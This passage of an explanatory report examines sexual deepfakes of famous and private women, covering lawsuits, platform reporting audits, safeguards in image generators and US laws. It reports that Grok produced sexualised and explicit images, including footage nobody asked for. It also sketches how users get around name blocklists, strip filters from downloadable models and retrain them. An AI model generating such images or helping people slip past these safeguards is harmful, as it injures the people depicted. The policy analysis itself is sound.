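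Al-Khatahtbeh says she reported the images on about 2 January, and that X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. She went to the police the next day, and about nine days later they advised her to make her account private. That would make it harder for her to reach readers as a writer, though it may be sensible for someone who uses X to talk to friends. According to the complaint, some of the images were still public on 20 March.

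She had some support that a private woman would not have had, though it has not yet brought her a remedy. CAIR, the largest Muslim civil rights organisation in the United States, publicly demanded that Musk stop Grok from making sexual images of women, including prominent Muslim women. The Brazilian newspaper Estadão also covered the lawsuit, in *Muçulmana processa X por montagens do Grok que removem hijab*.

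St. Clair's case is similar. She is Jewish, and some of the images she complained about included swastikas. In both cases users combined sexual humiliation with an attack on the woman's religion or ethnicity, so a count that records only "sexualised image of a woman" would miss the religious or ethnic abuse.

### Megan Thee Stallion's lawsuit

The rapper Megan Thee Stallion, whose legal name is Megan Pete, won a jury verdict over a sexual deepfake, but the case shows how little even a wealthy victim may recover. In October 2024 she sued Milagro Cooper, a Texas blogger known as Milagro Gramz. Pete alleged that Cooper had liked a post on X containing the video and urged her followers to watch it. The suit did not depend on Cooper having made the video.

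Another rapper, Tory Lanez, shot Pete in 2020 and is serving a ten-year sentence. Cooper told her followers that Pete had lied about the shooting under oath. On 1 December 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Cooper liable for defamation, for intentionally causing emotional distress and for promoting an altered sexual depiction.

Pete's testimony, as reported in CBS News' *Jurors rule in favor of Megan Thee Stallion*, also gives rare evidence of how such a video can harm a career. She said she had lost at least four music contracts worth about $1 million each because of the deepfake, and that she had felt her life was not worth living. Local 10's *Miami jury finds Milagro Gramz liable for defaming Megan Thee Stallion* (2025) reports the damages her lawyer suggested, and Lochrie (2025), in *Megan Thee Stallion Wins Defamation Trial*, cites an estimate of her legal fees from Rolling Stone.

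| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Damages her lawyer suggested | At least $30 million |
| Contracts she said she lost | At least about $4 million |
| Her expected legal fees | Over $1 million |
| Her four-week therapy programme | $240,000 |
| The jury's award | $75,000 |
| Part of the award for promoting the deepfake | $50,000 |

The award would have covered less than a third of the therapy. The jury may have doubted that the video caused all the losses, especially since Cooper was only one of the people spreading it. Pete has also asked for her legal fees, but AllHipHop's *Federal Judge Reinstates Megan Thee Stallion’s Defamation Claim Against Milagro Gramz* reports that the court will not consider them until it resolves any remaining motions or the appeal ends.

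Pete was not paid quickly after winning, either. The judge, Cecilia Altonaga, first cut the award to $59,000 because the jury had classed Cooper as a member of the media, and Pete had not sent Cooper the warning that Florida law requires before suing a media defendant for defamation. Altonaga restored the full amount in May 2026, after concluding that Cooper had been acting for Lanez and his family when she made the defamatory statements.

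Cooper appealed and asked the court to stop Pete from collecting in the meantime. *Judge Says Milagro Gramz Must Come Up With Megan Thee Stallion's Money* (Watkins, 2026) reports that Cooper would have had to post an $82,500 bond, which she said she could not afford. Altonaga refused her request, partly because Cooper's lack of money was the risk the bond is meant to cover. On 11 September the judge let Pete pursue the debt in Texas, where Cooper lives, according to Baller Alert's *Megan Thee Stallion Can Enforce $75K Milagro Gramz Judgment in Texas*. The order did not itself transfer any money. In April, Altonaga had also refused to restrict what Cooper could say about Pete in future.

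Few people could spend more than $1 million to win $75,000 from someone who says she can't pay. The verdict may still have been worth it to Pete because it publicly established that Cooper had defamed her. The money also paid for the legal work that showed Cooper had deleted thousands of text messages after receiving formal notice to keep them. Another judge allowed the jury to draw conclusions from that.

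The role of race is harder to determine. The ABA Journal reports claims that Black celebrities are singled out. It cites a 2024 NBC News examination of 12 YouTube channels whose AI-made fake news about notable Black people had attracted millions of views. In February 2026 the civil rights lawyer Ben Crump complained to the Federal Trade Commission and California's attorney general that YouTube inconsistently enforced its rules against impersonation and misinformation.

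That evidence concerns false stories more than sexual images, and a search of channels about Black celebrities can't show whether there are fewer false stories about white celebrities. In Pete's case, the trial record points to a more specific motive, to discredit a woman whose testimony had helped convict Lanez. Racist assumptions about Black women may have made the attacks more persuasive to some viewers, but the verdict did not depend on whether they did.

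### Does attention to celebrities help everyone else?

Some people argue that the focus on famous victims is useful because their cases produce laws and tools that everyone can use. Others argue that these cases direct help towards people who already have the most resources.

Good evidence supports the first argument. The bill that four senators introduced after the Swift images covered victims in general. After the Oversight Board's 2024 decision, Meta added AI-made images to its policy against nonconsensual intimate images, a change that protects people whether or not they are famous. Al-Khatahtbeh wants the court to make Grok refuse any request to undress an identifiable real person. If she wins, women who could never afford such a lawsuit would also benefit.

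But the private woman's case shows that these benefits can be incomplete. In 2024 the Oversight Board asked Meta to treat signs of AI manipulation as evidence that a person had not consented. This would have helped private people most, because they could not rely on press coverage, but Meta did not adopt it. Almost two years later the Board found that Meta had not meaningfully implemented its other recommendations for clearer rules either, including replacing the word "photoshop".

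This does not prove that the famous women's cases took help away from anyone. The Board used those cases to argue for private victims, and it was Meta that rejected the proposal. Tools that depend on recognising someone are better evidence for the second argument. Meta uses face matching to find scam advertisements that imitate the public figures in its system. The Board considered a voluntary version for people worried about sexual images, but rejected it because facial recognition threatens privacy and can be biased. Those objections are serious, but as a result a star may have her face protected in advertisements while a private woman has to search for fakes of herself.

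How a remedy works therefore matters more than whose case inspired it. If a company stops its generator from undressing people, a private woman benefits without hiring a lawyer or even knowing that someone tried. Famous women will benefit first when a company waits for news reports before adding an image to its blocking database, though those from countries whose news it overlooks may have to wait along with private women.

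Class is the least studied part of this dispute. Twomey and colleagues studied only celebrities, and the large counts of deepfakes record who appears in them but not what victims earn or whether they got help. Lawsuits give more detail but overrepresent people who can afford a lawyer or find a firm willing to take their case. A better study would compare how long similar images of rich and poor victims stayed up after the victims complained.

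## Safeguards in AI tools and on platforms

A company can stop a sexual deepfake when it trains an image generator, when a user asks for a picture, when the picture is finished, or when somebody posts, searches for or reports it. Preventing the picture from being made protects even people who never learn that anyone tried to make one. Once it is online, protection usually depends on somebody noticing it.

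### Training data

Developers can remove pornography from an image generator's training pictures so that the model learns less about naked bodies. This protects famous and unknown people equally because it doesn't depend on recognising anyone.

But filtering doesn't completely remove a model's ability to make sexual images. Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still produce sexual images of children after developers had filtered the training data. One likely reason is that a generator can combine things it learned separately, such as faces from one set of pictures and bodies from another. Anyone who downloads a model can also restore the ability by training it further on pornography. Filtering therefore works best for models that run only on a company's own servers.

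Removing pictures of famous people from a model's training data would make it harder to generate images of an actress from her name alone, but it would not protect her, or any other woman, if a user uploads her photograph.

### Lists of protected names

A generator can block any request that names someone on a list. Some systems also compare faces with reference pictures, as Meta does to detect scam advertisements. Lists are inexpensive and can block content that a rule about sexual images doesn't cover, such as a fake endorsement by Martin Lewis.

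A list of blocked names protects only the people someone thought to add. An American company would probably add Taylor Swift long before a Guatemalan newscaster. Users can also get around the list by describing the person or uploading a photograph instead of typing the name.

Lists of blocked names are a reasonable safeguard for tools that accept only text. An image generator usually can't depict a private person from her name, because its training data contains few or no pictures labelled with that name. The people it can imitate are mostly famous, so a good list covers most of them.

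This defence fails once the tool accepts photographs, because the user can then supply a picture of anyone. On the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, even a complete list of celebrities would have covered only about a quarter of the requests for sexual images.

### Rules that cover any real person

A company can instead refuse to sexualise images of any real person. Its software then has to detect only that a photograph shows a real person and that the requested change is sexual, without identifying the person. Public figures and private individuals get the same protection without having to apply for it.

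The rule also stops some people from editing pictures of themselves. That seems acceptable, because users claimed to be the person pictured in less than 4% of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed on Grok, and Grok had no way to check the claim. Deciding what counts as sexual is a harder problem, since a rule about nudity and swimwear wouldn't cover edits that remove a hijab. The rule doesn't cover scams either, so a company that wants to prevent both kinds of abuse still needs some protection for famous names.

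When a user uploads a photograph, software can refuse to undress any realistic person in it, which prevents the sexual image from being made. But the software can't tell from the photograph whether the person consented, and asking the user doesn't help much because it can't verify the answer.

A second check examines the finished image before the user sees it, which can catch pictures that came from innocent wording. For example, Grok Imagine produced explicit footage of Swift for a user who hadn't asked for it, and a filter that checked only the request would have missed it.

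Even a small error rate can let many images through on a large service. A filter that caught 99% of the roughly three million sexualised images that Grok posted in 11 days would have missed about 30,000, or more than 2,700 a day.

### What the main tools did in 2026

Both approaches were in use in 2026. The restriction xAI placed on Grok in January and Civitai's ban on models of real people apply to everyone. OpenAI and Google also prohibit intimate images made without consent. A general rule is fair, but it protects people only as well as the software enforces it. Ding and colleagues cite a Wired investigation which found that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to change women's clothes into bikinis in photographs.

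TikTok's owner, ByteDance, improved protection for famous people in its video generator, Seedance, after American film studios complained about an earlier version. The studios had lawyers and valuable films to defend. PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* reports that the newer version blocks deepfakes of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt along with other Hollywood material. But tests with film stars can't show whether Seedance would refuse a photograph of someone who isn't famous.

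In July 2026 the Hollywood talent agency CAA called on Meta to better protect people's likenesses in its new image generator, Muse (Ray, 2026, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). CAA represents stars, but its demand concerned users' likenesses in general. Private people would benefit from the agency's influence if Meta responded with a rule for everyone, but not if it only blocked the names of CAA's clients.

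### Likeness by consent

OpenAI's video app Sora, launched in September 2025, let users choose who could put them in videos. A user first recorded a short clip of their face and voice, which the app used to verify their identity and reproduce their likeness. They could withdraw permission later.

A list of protected names protects only the people on it, while a consent system is supposed to protect everyone who hasn't enrolled. In principle, the consent system is much fairer to private people, because they don't have to do anything to be protected.

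A tool that requires consent has to detect when a user is trying to depict someone who hasn't agreed. For private people, it can refuse uploaded photographs of anyone who hasn't enrolled. For celebrities, the company also needs a list of famous names, because the model may already have learned their faces in training. The app also needs rules about what users can make with the likeness of someone who has agreed, since a streamer who lets strangers use hers for jokes has not agreed to a sexual video.

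Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the company dropped it while cutting projects that needed a lot of server capacity, so the closure is not evidence that the consent controls failed. Those controls will matter again if OpenAI brings Sora back.

### Downloadable models

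Most of these checks work only if a company runs the generator. Someone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own computer can turn off a name filter or an image check, and nobody else will see the request.

Sellers of sexual AI images seem to consider safeguards when choosing their tools. In *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman examined 593 listings offering such images on Fiverr, a website where freelancers advertise their work. They compared the tools these sellers named with those named by sellers in Fiverr's ordinary "AI Artists" category.

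| Tool named in the listing | Sexual AI services | AI artists |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion (downloadable) | 24.3% | 21.1% |
| Midjourney (company-run) | 4.2% | 47.4% |

Stable Diffusion was about equally common in both groups, but Midjourney almost disappeared from the sexual listings. This suggests that restrictions on company-run tools have an effect, although they send some of the business elsewhere. Many of the listings may have involved invented people, since only 1.4% required photographs of a real person. However, 82.8% offered features that could be used for deepfakes, such as face swaps. Fiverr prohibits both deepfakes and sexual content, so its rules were not working well either.

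Websites that host models can delete them, but not the copies people have already saved. After Civitai's ban, users put thousands of its models on Hugging Face. *It Takes a Forum* describes 4chan users who share identity models through temporary file-hosting sites and private messaging apps, and post links to web archives to recover deleted material. An identity model is a small file, so a single person with a copy can make it available again.

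Deletion can still deter people with less skill or patience. The nudification model mentioned most often on 4chan came up 1,049 times there and only 18 times in the six Reddit communities in the study, even though the 4chan sample was less than four times as large. Reddit users were more interested in commercial tools that do the work for them. On 4chan, members who taught others were linked to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer began making images. Many beginners evidently need help, and a well-organised site where they can search for a ready-made model provides some of it.

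Ding and colleagues point out that nudification sites say they use generative AI but don't name the model, so outsiders can't tell whose model a site uses or ask its developer to act.

### Hash matching

Once a platform knows about an abusive picture, it can find copies by hash matching, the method behind Meta's picture banks.

A simple fingerprinting method divides a picture into eight squares and measures the brightness of each. It writes 1 for every square brighter than the picture's average and 0 for the others. The brightness values below are invented.

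| Picture | Brightness of the eight squares | Fingerprint | Differences from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fake | 200, 180, 60, 40, 190, 90, 50, 70 | 11001000 | 0 |
| Slightly altered copy | 205, 178, 66, 45, 188, 97, 52, 73 | 11001000 | 0 |
| New fake of the same woman | 70, 190, 180, 60, 50, 200, 90, 160 | 01100101 | 5 |

The copy has the same fingerprint, although its brightness values differ slightly, perhaps because someone saved it at lower quality. The new fake shows the same woman in a different pose and against a different background, so five of the eight digits in its fingerprint differ. The fingerprint records the pattern of light and dark, not who is in the picture.

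Loosening the match doesn't solve this. If the system accepted up to five differences, it would catch the new fake but would also match 219 of the 256 possible fingerprints, including those of most holiday photographs. Real systems use much longer fingerprints, which reduces false matches, but newly generated pictures still register as new, and a large enough edit can make an old picture register as new too.

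Hashing is therefore well suited to a picture that thousands of people repost, like the most widely shared Swift images. It is much less useful to the celebrities 4chan users target most often, because each different picture needs its own fingerprint. A private person has the same difficulty if someone keeps making new pictures of them. *Mapping the Burden*, a Harvard white paper (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026), warns that abusers may quickly produce new versions from the same photograph when they learn the victim is getting the old ones removed.

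StopNCII, a voluntary registry, lets adults register digital fingerprints of intimate images of themselves. Meta, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit and X take part. A victim doesn't have to be famous or wait for a reporter to notice her case. But she needs a copy of the image to register it, and many victims probably never learn that the image exists.

### Search results

A search engine can rank abusive pages lower or remove them from its results. The pages stay online, but people are less likely to find them, including employers and relatives who were searching for something else.

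Sites for sexual deepfakes have been easy to find through Google. Ding and colleagues cite a test by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who ran 6,000 Google searches covering 100 public figures, among them singers, broadcasters, politicians and chess players. When she combined a name with the word "deepfake", a site for sexual deepfakes appeared on the first page of results 99.69% of the time. People who type that word may well be looking for such a site, and the figure doesn't show what a search for the name alone would find.

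According to the National Association of Attorneys General, 47 attorneys general from US states and territories asked Google, Microsoft and Yahoo in August 2025 to treat searches related to sexual deepfakes like searches for bomb-making instructions, by showing warnings and steering people elsewhere. Demoting whole sites in this way would protect everyone depicted on them, including people who don't know they appear there.

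Removing pages one at a time helps only people who request it. To qualify under Google's form, a person must be shown nude, in a sexual act or in an intimate state, must not have consented, and must not currently be earning money from the content. The last condition could exclude a performer whose paid scene someone has reposted or altered. Harlan and colleagues note that victims who search for the pages and click on them can make the material rank higher.

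Apple and Google prohibit nudification apps in their app stores, and they removed dozens of them after press coverage in early 2026. In April, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, published a study in which searches in both stores still turned up such apps, which together had been downloaded 483 million times.

### Reporting a picture

When other safeguards fail, someone has to report the image. Between February and May 2026, Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search. All seven allowed reports without an account, but they categorized intimate images differently. Reddit had a category for them at the top of its menu. Facebook and Instagram put them under bullying or adult content. Snapchat's option was "They leaked/are threatening to leak my nudes", which doesn't clearly cover AI-generated images.

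None of the seven platforms gave a clear date for a decision. TikTok and X hid a reported picture from the person who reported it but left it visible to others during the review. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh says this happened to her on X. Hiding the picture spares the victim from seeing it again but makes it harder for her to know whether it is still up.

Harlan and colleagues propose that platforms remove a picture as soon as the person depicted says she didn't consent, then review it and restore it if she was wrong. This is a good rule for nude pictures, because wrongly hiding one for a few days usually does much less damage than leaving real abuse online. It would need a proper appeals process, though, since people could file false reports against performers or political satire.

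### Nudity reports and copyright complaints on X

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the audit of X in which copyright complaints worked but reports of nonconsensual nudity did not. Li Qiwei, a researcher at the University of Michigan, led the team, which generated nude pictures of five women who don't exist. The team used face recognition and reverse image searches to check that the pictures didn't resemble anyone real. Ten new accounts posted each picture once, for a total of 50 posts. The team reported half of the posts as copyright violations and half as nonconsensual nudity.

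| | Copyright complaint | Nudity report |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within three weeks | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20 hours | |
| Accounts temporarily suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Street address required | Yes | No |
| Official ID required | No | Yes |

Chance is not a plausible explanation for results of 25 and 0. The ID requirement may have complicated the test, because a fictional woman has no genuine ID. But X didn't reply to any of the nudity reports, so nothing suggests that it considered and rejected them. The posts averaged only eight views each, and X might have acted faster on a picture that was spreading. All five women also looked white and fairly young, so the audit can't show whether X treats other women differently.

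Before the main test, the team found that reporting one copy of a picture did not lead X to remove another, even when the same account had posted both. X could have found these copies with ordinary hash matching.

Copyright law requires platforms to act promptly on a valid complaint, but in 2024 no federal law required the same for intimate images. "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't," Li told the university in Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*. The audit doesn't separate the law's effect from that of other differences between the two procedures, but the law is the most likely explanation.

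Many victims of deepfakes can't use the faster route, a copyright complaint, because the photographer normally owns the copyright in a photograph. A woman owns the copyright in her selfies but not in a picture that a friend took of her. Celebrities may be worse off than private people, because photographers and agencies own the copyright in most professional pictures of them. In a face swap, the studio that filmed the pornographic scene may have the strongest claim. A picture from an identity model may draw on 20 photographs by 20 different people without copying any of them.

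Even a woman who owns the original selfie may not match the audit's perfect success rate, because the researchers reported exact copies of pictures they said were theirs. If someone has turned her selfie into a nude, she did not make the fake, and X might dispute whether it copies her selfie. X also forwards the complaint, including her name and address, to the person who posted the picture, which could be dangerous if he is stalking her.

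In 2024, a woman who didn't own the photograph could therefore only use X's nudity report, and X removed none of the images reported that way in the audit. Since May 2026, American law has required platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, regardless of who owns the photograph. X has added a reporting option for this, and repeating the audit would show whether it works. Li also warned that fast removal could take down lawful material.

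### What victims experience

For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, presented at a conference in April 2026, Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 adults in the United States who had tried to get intimate images removed. Many of the cases involved real photographs, but someone reporting a deepfake uses most of the same forms.

The participants' most common complaint was that platforms responded late or not at all. One woman's picture stayed on Tumblr for two weeks, and by then other sites had copied it. Someone stole another participant's photographs from Snapchat, and to report them to Google, the participant had to find the pictures again and take screenshots. The websites kept reposting them, so the participant filled out Google's form four to six times, about every two or three days.

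Some victims tried to get more attention by recruiting others. One reported an impersonating account every day and asked 10 to 15 friends to report it too. Instagram eventually disabled the account for three days. Swift's fans did something similar on a larger scale, but asking friends for help requires telling them about the pictures, which many victims can't bear to do.

Only a few participants had lawyers, and platforms responded much better to those who did. Even so, one woman's lawyer needed almost seven weeks and lawsuits in more than one state to learn from Instagram who was sending pictures of her to people she knew.

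Participants spent anywhere from a few hours to two or three years on reporting, and two were still doing it when the researchers spoke to them. One woman left out part of her story when she reported to Reddit, because Discord had locked her out for several days after an earlier report and she was afraid Reddit would ban her too. The study had only thirteen participants, so it can't show how common these experiences are. It also leaves out victims who gave up before filing a report, so it may miss some of the people the forms serve worst.

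## What the law gives a public figure

American law protected famous people's reputations and endorsement income long before it dealt with sexual deepfakes. Each of these older laws covers part of the problem, and some help a star more than a private person. The newer laws on sexual deepfakes apply to everyone, but the federal criminal law excludes anything that is "a matter of public concern", which could greatly affect politicians.

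### Defamation and parody

Defamation law covers false statements of fact that damage someone's reputation. A realistic fake nude can count as one because it implies that the woman posed for it. But if the maker labels the picture as AI, or posts it on a site where everything is a deepfake, viewers won't believe anything false about her. Her claim then probably fails, even though she may still suffer most of the harm.

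Public figures also have to prove more than private people do in a defamation suit. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and the cases that followed it, they have had to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. A private person usually has to show only that the publisher was careless. The higher burden makes little difference in a suit against the person who made a deepfake, who knows the picture is false, but it makes it harder to sue the thousands of people who repost it, since many can say they thought it was real.

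Public figures face another obstacle if the maker of a deepfake calls it a joke. Hustler magazine printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that a public figure can't win damages for emotional distress over such a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact that the publisher knew or strongly suspected was false. Readers couldn't reasonably have taken the advertisement as fact, so Falwell lost. Someone who labels his deepfake of a senator "satire" would cite this case, but a court might treat a photorealistic nude differently from a written joke.

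### Copyright

Only copyright complaints worked in the 2024 audit of X, but the photographer usually owns the copyright. In 2019, for example, a photographer sued the model Emily Ratajkowski for posting his picture of her on Instagram. American copyright owners must also register a photograph before they can sue over it, and few people register their selfies.

### The right of publicity

A right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their name or likeness. The United States has no general federal law granting this right, and state laws differ. California's statute allows people to sue anyone who knowingly uses their name, voice or likeness on a product or in advertising. They can recover their losses or $750, whichever is greater, plus the profits from the use.

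That formula favours people whose likeness sells. Suppose an advertiser fakes endorsements from a singer who normally charges $500,000 and a nurse whom no company would pay. The singer can claim $500,000 in lost fees, while the nurse may get only $750 and a share of any profits. Some versions of the right depend on fame even more directly. When Ford hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler in a car commercial, a federal appeals court let Midler sue in 1988 because her voice was distinctive and widely known. An unknown singer with an equally distinctive voice would have failed that test.

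Local fame can be enough to sue a platform over the use of one's image. Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newscaster, found that advertisers had used a security camera picture of her to promote a dating service on Facebook. Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from most lawsuits over what other people post, but it makes an exception for intellectual property claims. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that the exception covers a state right of publicity, so Hepp could sue Facebook. The federal appeals court for California and other western states reads the exception more narrowly, so Hepp might have lost there.

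This right suits scams like the fake Ronaldo advertisement, if the victim can find someone to sue. It fits sexual deepfakes badly, because a person who posts a fake nude on a message board for free has not sold or advertised anything.

### What the Take It Down Act makes a crime

The TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) grew out of a case whose victims were not public figures. In 2023 a student in Aledo, Texas, used software to make fake nude pictures of female classmates and posted them on Snapchat. The pictures stayed up for months, until Senator Ted Cruz contacted the company, which removed them within an hour. Cruz said the pictures would have come down at once if the girls had been Taylor Swift, and that the girls should have the same right.

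The Act created a federal crime, in force since May 2025, and a separate removal duty for platforms. For a deepfake of an adult, the prosecutor must prove every part of the offence beyond reasonable doubt.

The picture must show an identifiable person, and a reasonable viewer must be unable to tell it from a real one. The Act therefore doesn't cover a cartoon of a naked politician. A realistic picture with a large "AI" watermark is a less clear case, because the test applies to the picture "as a whole". The picture must also be intimate, which an earlier federal law defines as showing uncovered genitals, female nipples, sexual fluids or explicit sexual conduct. An ordinary bikini picture doesn't meet that definition, so the Act wouldn't cover many of the images Grok made in January 2026, however humiliating they were.

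The defendant must have knowingly published the picture online without the consent of the person shown. Letting someone make a picture doesn't count as consent to publish it. Making a deepfake and keeping it doesn't count as publishing. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal analysis for members of Congress, adds that sending a picture to one other person may not count either, because the Act doesn't define "publish". Someone who reposts a fake believing it is real might also avoid liability, if courts require proof that he knew it was fake.

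The person must not have voluntarily exposed "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting. A defendant could argue that an actress who has appeared nude in a film fails this condition, but she should win because the fake shows a body or an act that she never exposed. The porn actor in Kirkpatrick's example would have a harder time, because the deepfake copies a published scene frame by frame.

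Finally, the publisher must have intended harm or caused it. Causing harm is enough even without intent, which is important for celebrities because many makers describe themselves as admirers and would deny wanting to hurt anyone. The harm can be psychological, so a star doesn't have to show that she lost work. But when hundreds of people post similar fakes, a prosecutor may struggle to show that one man's post hurt her. Jurors may also share the belief, found in the experiments by Fido and colleagues, that fame makes such pictures hurt less.

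The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish a deepfake of an adult carries up to 18 months, six months less than the same threat with a real picture. A convicted offender must also compensate the victim and forfeit any profits.

### When a sexual picture is a matter of public concern

The prosecutor must also prove that what the picture depicts is not a matter of public concern. The Congressional Research Service thinks Congress took this phrase from the Supreme Court's free-speech cases. The Court applies it to speech about any political, social or other concern to the community, and to subjects of legitimate news interest. A loose reading could cover almost anything about a president or a film star.

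Courts have disagreed about real sexual images of well-known people. In 2014 a Florida appeals court treated Gawker's article and video excerpts about the wrestler Hulk Hogan's sex life as a matter of public concern, partly because he had discussed it publicly. Two years later a jury in the same case awarded him $140 million. In 2021 a Los Angeles judge dismissed former congresswoman Katie Hill's claim against the Daily Mail over nude pictures, reasoning that they bore on her character and fitness for office.

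That reasoning doesn't apply to a deepfake. Voters may learn something about a politician's conduct from a real photograph of her with a member of her staff, but they can't from a fabricated one, because the event never happened. The fake's existence may be newsworthy, and reporters should be able to write about it, but they don't need to publish the nude picture to do so. California's civil law on sexual deepfakes similarly provides that such material is not newsworthy solely because the person in it is a public figure.

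The Act is hardest to apply to satire. In July 2025 the cartoon series *South Park* ended an episode with a deepfake of Donald Trump walking naked through a desert, in a joke about his legal settlement with the show's parent company. The scene was plainly political commentary and too absurd for a reasonable viewer to mistake for real footage, so two parts of the offence would be missing. A realistic nude of a congresswoman with a slogan about her voting record is much less like commentary. If adding a slogan were enough to make such an image legal, the Act would protect politicians far less than anyone else. Courts should probably ask whether the nudity itself makes a political point, though no appeals court has settled the question.

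For a singer the exception should rarely matter. Public curiosity about her body is not the same as news interest in something she did.

### Removal within 48 hours

Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' posts, and sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent, have had to remove an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request. The person depicted, or someone she authorises, such as her lawyer, must sign the request, say where the picture is, state in good faith that she didn't consent and give contact details. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find any known identical copies, but a new fake made from the same photograph doesn't count as one.

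A politician doesn't have to prove harm, or that the picture is not a matter of public concern, to get it removed. She can therefore have it removed even if its publisher has committed no crime.

Email services are exempt, as are sites that mainly offer material they have chosen themselves. The FTC enforces the duty and can seek penalties of about $53,000 per violation. The Act doesn't let the victim sue a platform that ignores her.

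There are two legal doubts about the removal duty. A platform could argue that it has to remove only real pictures, because the removal part of the Act covers only "intimate visual depictions", while the criminal part mentions "digital forgeries" separately. The Congressional Research Service sets out both readings without choosing, but the broader reading, which includes digital forgeries, seems much stronger because the Act defines them as a type of intimate visual depiction. It is also unclear whether Section 230 still protects a platform that the FTC penalises, since the Act doesn't address this.

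### The free-speech objections

The Act restricts speech because of its content, so a court may uphold the crime only if it is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling public interest. Few laws pass this test. Supporters can point to the highest courts of six states, which have upheld similar laws against sharing intimate images, most of them under the same test, though one ruling doesn't bind other courts. But those cases concerned real pictures, and a fake discloses no private fact. The government would instead have to rely on the damage to the person's dignity and safety, which seems a strong enough reason when the picture is realistic and the person never agreed to it.

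The removal duty is more vulnerable. A platform that wrongly leaves a picture up risks a penalty, while the Act protects it from liability for removing a lawful picture in good faith. Two days leaves little time to investigate, so the safest policy is to delete whatever someone reports. Unlike American copyright law, the Act gives the person who posted the picture no formal way to contest its removal. People could file false requests to take down legal pornography, journalism or satire.

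Critics also worry about who benefits. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image-based abuse, warned instead that platforms friendly with the administration might ignore removal requests because they don't expect the FTC to act. Digital rights groups added that the removal duty might cover private messages and pressure companies to weaken encryption.

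Fast removal is justified because wrongly hiding a nude picture usually does less damage than leaving abuse online. That doesn't justify the lack of an appeal, since Congress could let the poster contest a removal afterwards without slowing it down.

### The DEFIANCE bill

The Take It Down Act leaves the decision to prosecute with the government. A 2022 federal law lets people sue over intimate images disclosed without their consent, but courts have not settled whether it covers deepfakes. The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, which the U.S. Senate passed on 13 January 2026, would make clear that people can sue over deepfakes.

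It would let the person depicted sue anyone who knowingly shared a sexual deepfake, made or kept one in order to share it, or asked for one and received it. The defendant must have known, or recklessly ignored the possibility, that she didn't consent. She could also sue someone who made a deepfake without meaning to share it, if he knew or recklessly ignored that it had harmed her or was likely to. That could cover the customer of a nudification site, though perhaps not the man in Öhman's thought experiment, whose victim can never find out.

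She could claim either her actual losses and the defendant's profits or fixed damages of $150,000, rising to $250,000 if the conduct is linked to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. The fixed sum is the fairest part of the bill. Under a right of publicity, the nurse's claim is worth a tiny fraction of the singer's, but under the bill both could claim $150,000 without proving any loss. That sum is twice what the jury awarded Megan Thee Stallion. The victim would have ten years from discovering the deepfake to sue, and a judge could let her use a pseudonym and order the defendant to pay her legal fees. Labelling the picture as fake would be no defence. The bill also covers a picture that identifies her only through a caption.

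None of this helps a public figure if she can't find the person who made the deepfake, or if that person has no money. Paris Hilton says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, and even she could hardly sue over 1% of them.

Senator Cynthia Lummis objected to an earlier version of the bill in 2024, arguing that platforms that try in good faith to remove deepfakes could face a flood of lawsuits. Supporters reply that the bill targets the people who make and spread the images. Fight for the Future campaigns against online censorship and opposed the removal duty in the Take It Down Act, but in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* it calls this bill specific enough to keep lawful speech safe.

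The House of Representatives has still not voted on the bill. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reports that Hilton returned on 17 November to ask for a vote. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a tracker that records members' own statements, listed the bill as held at the House desk on 2 December. It showed eight members of Congress on record in favour, none against and 525 with no stated position. The delay is therefore not due to open opposition. If the House doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to start again.

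### The NO FAKES bill

Neither the Take It Down Act nor the DEFIANCE bill covers a deepfake of Martin Lewis selling bitcoin. The *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would cover it by creating a federal right over any realistic AI replica of a person's voice or appearance. According to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, people and companies would be liable for distributing an unauthorised replica, and platforms would be liable for hosting one they know is unauthorised.

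The right would belong to everyone, but parts of the bill reflect the concerns of people who sell their likeness. The Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* (2026), a summary by the adult industry's trade association, notes that a licence would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years while the person is alive. PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, reports that someone whose replica resembled a real person by accident could use that as a defence only if the public doesn't recognise that person or her likeness has no commercial value. An unknown woman might therefore have to dispute a claim of coincidence that could not be used against a star.

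News, commentary and satire would be exempt unless the replica shows sexually explicit conduct. This rule is stricter than the public-concern test and could cover some political satire that the Take It Down Act does not.

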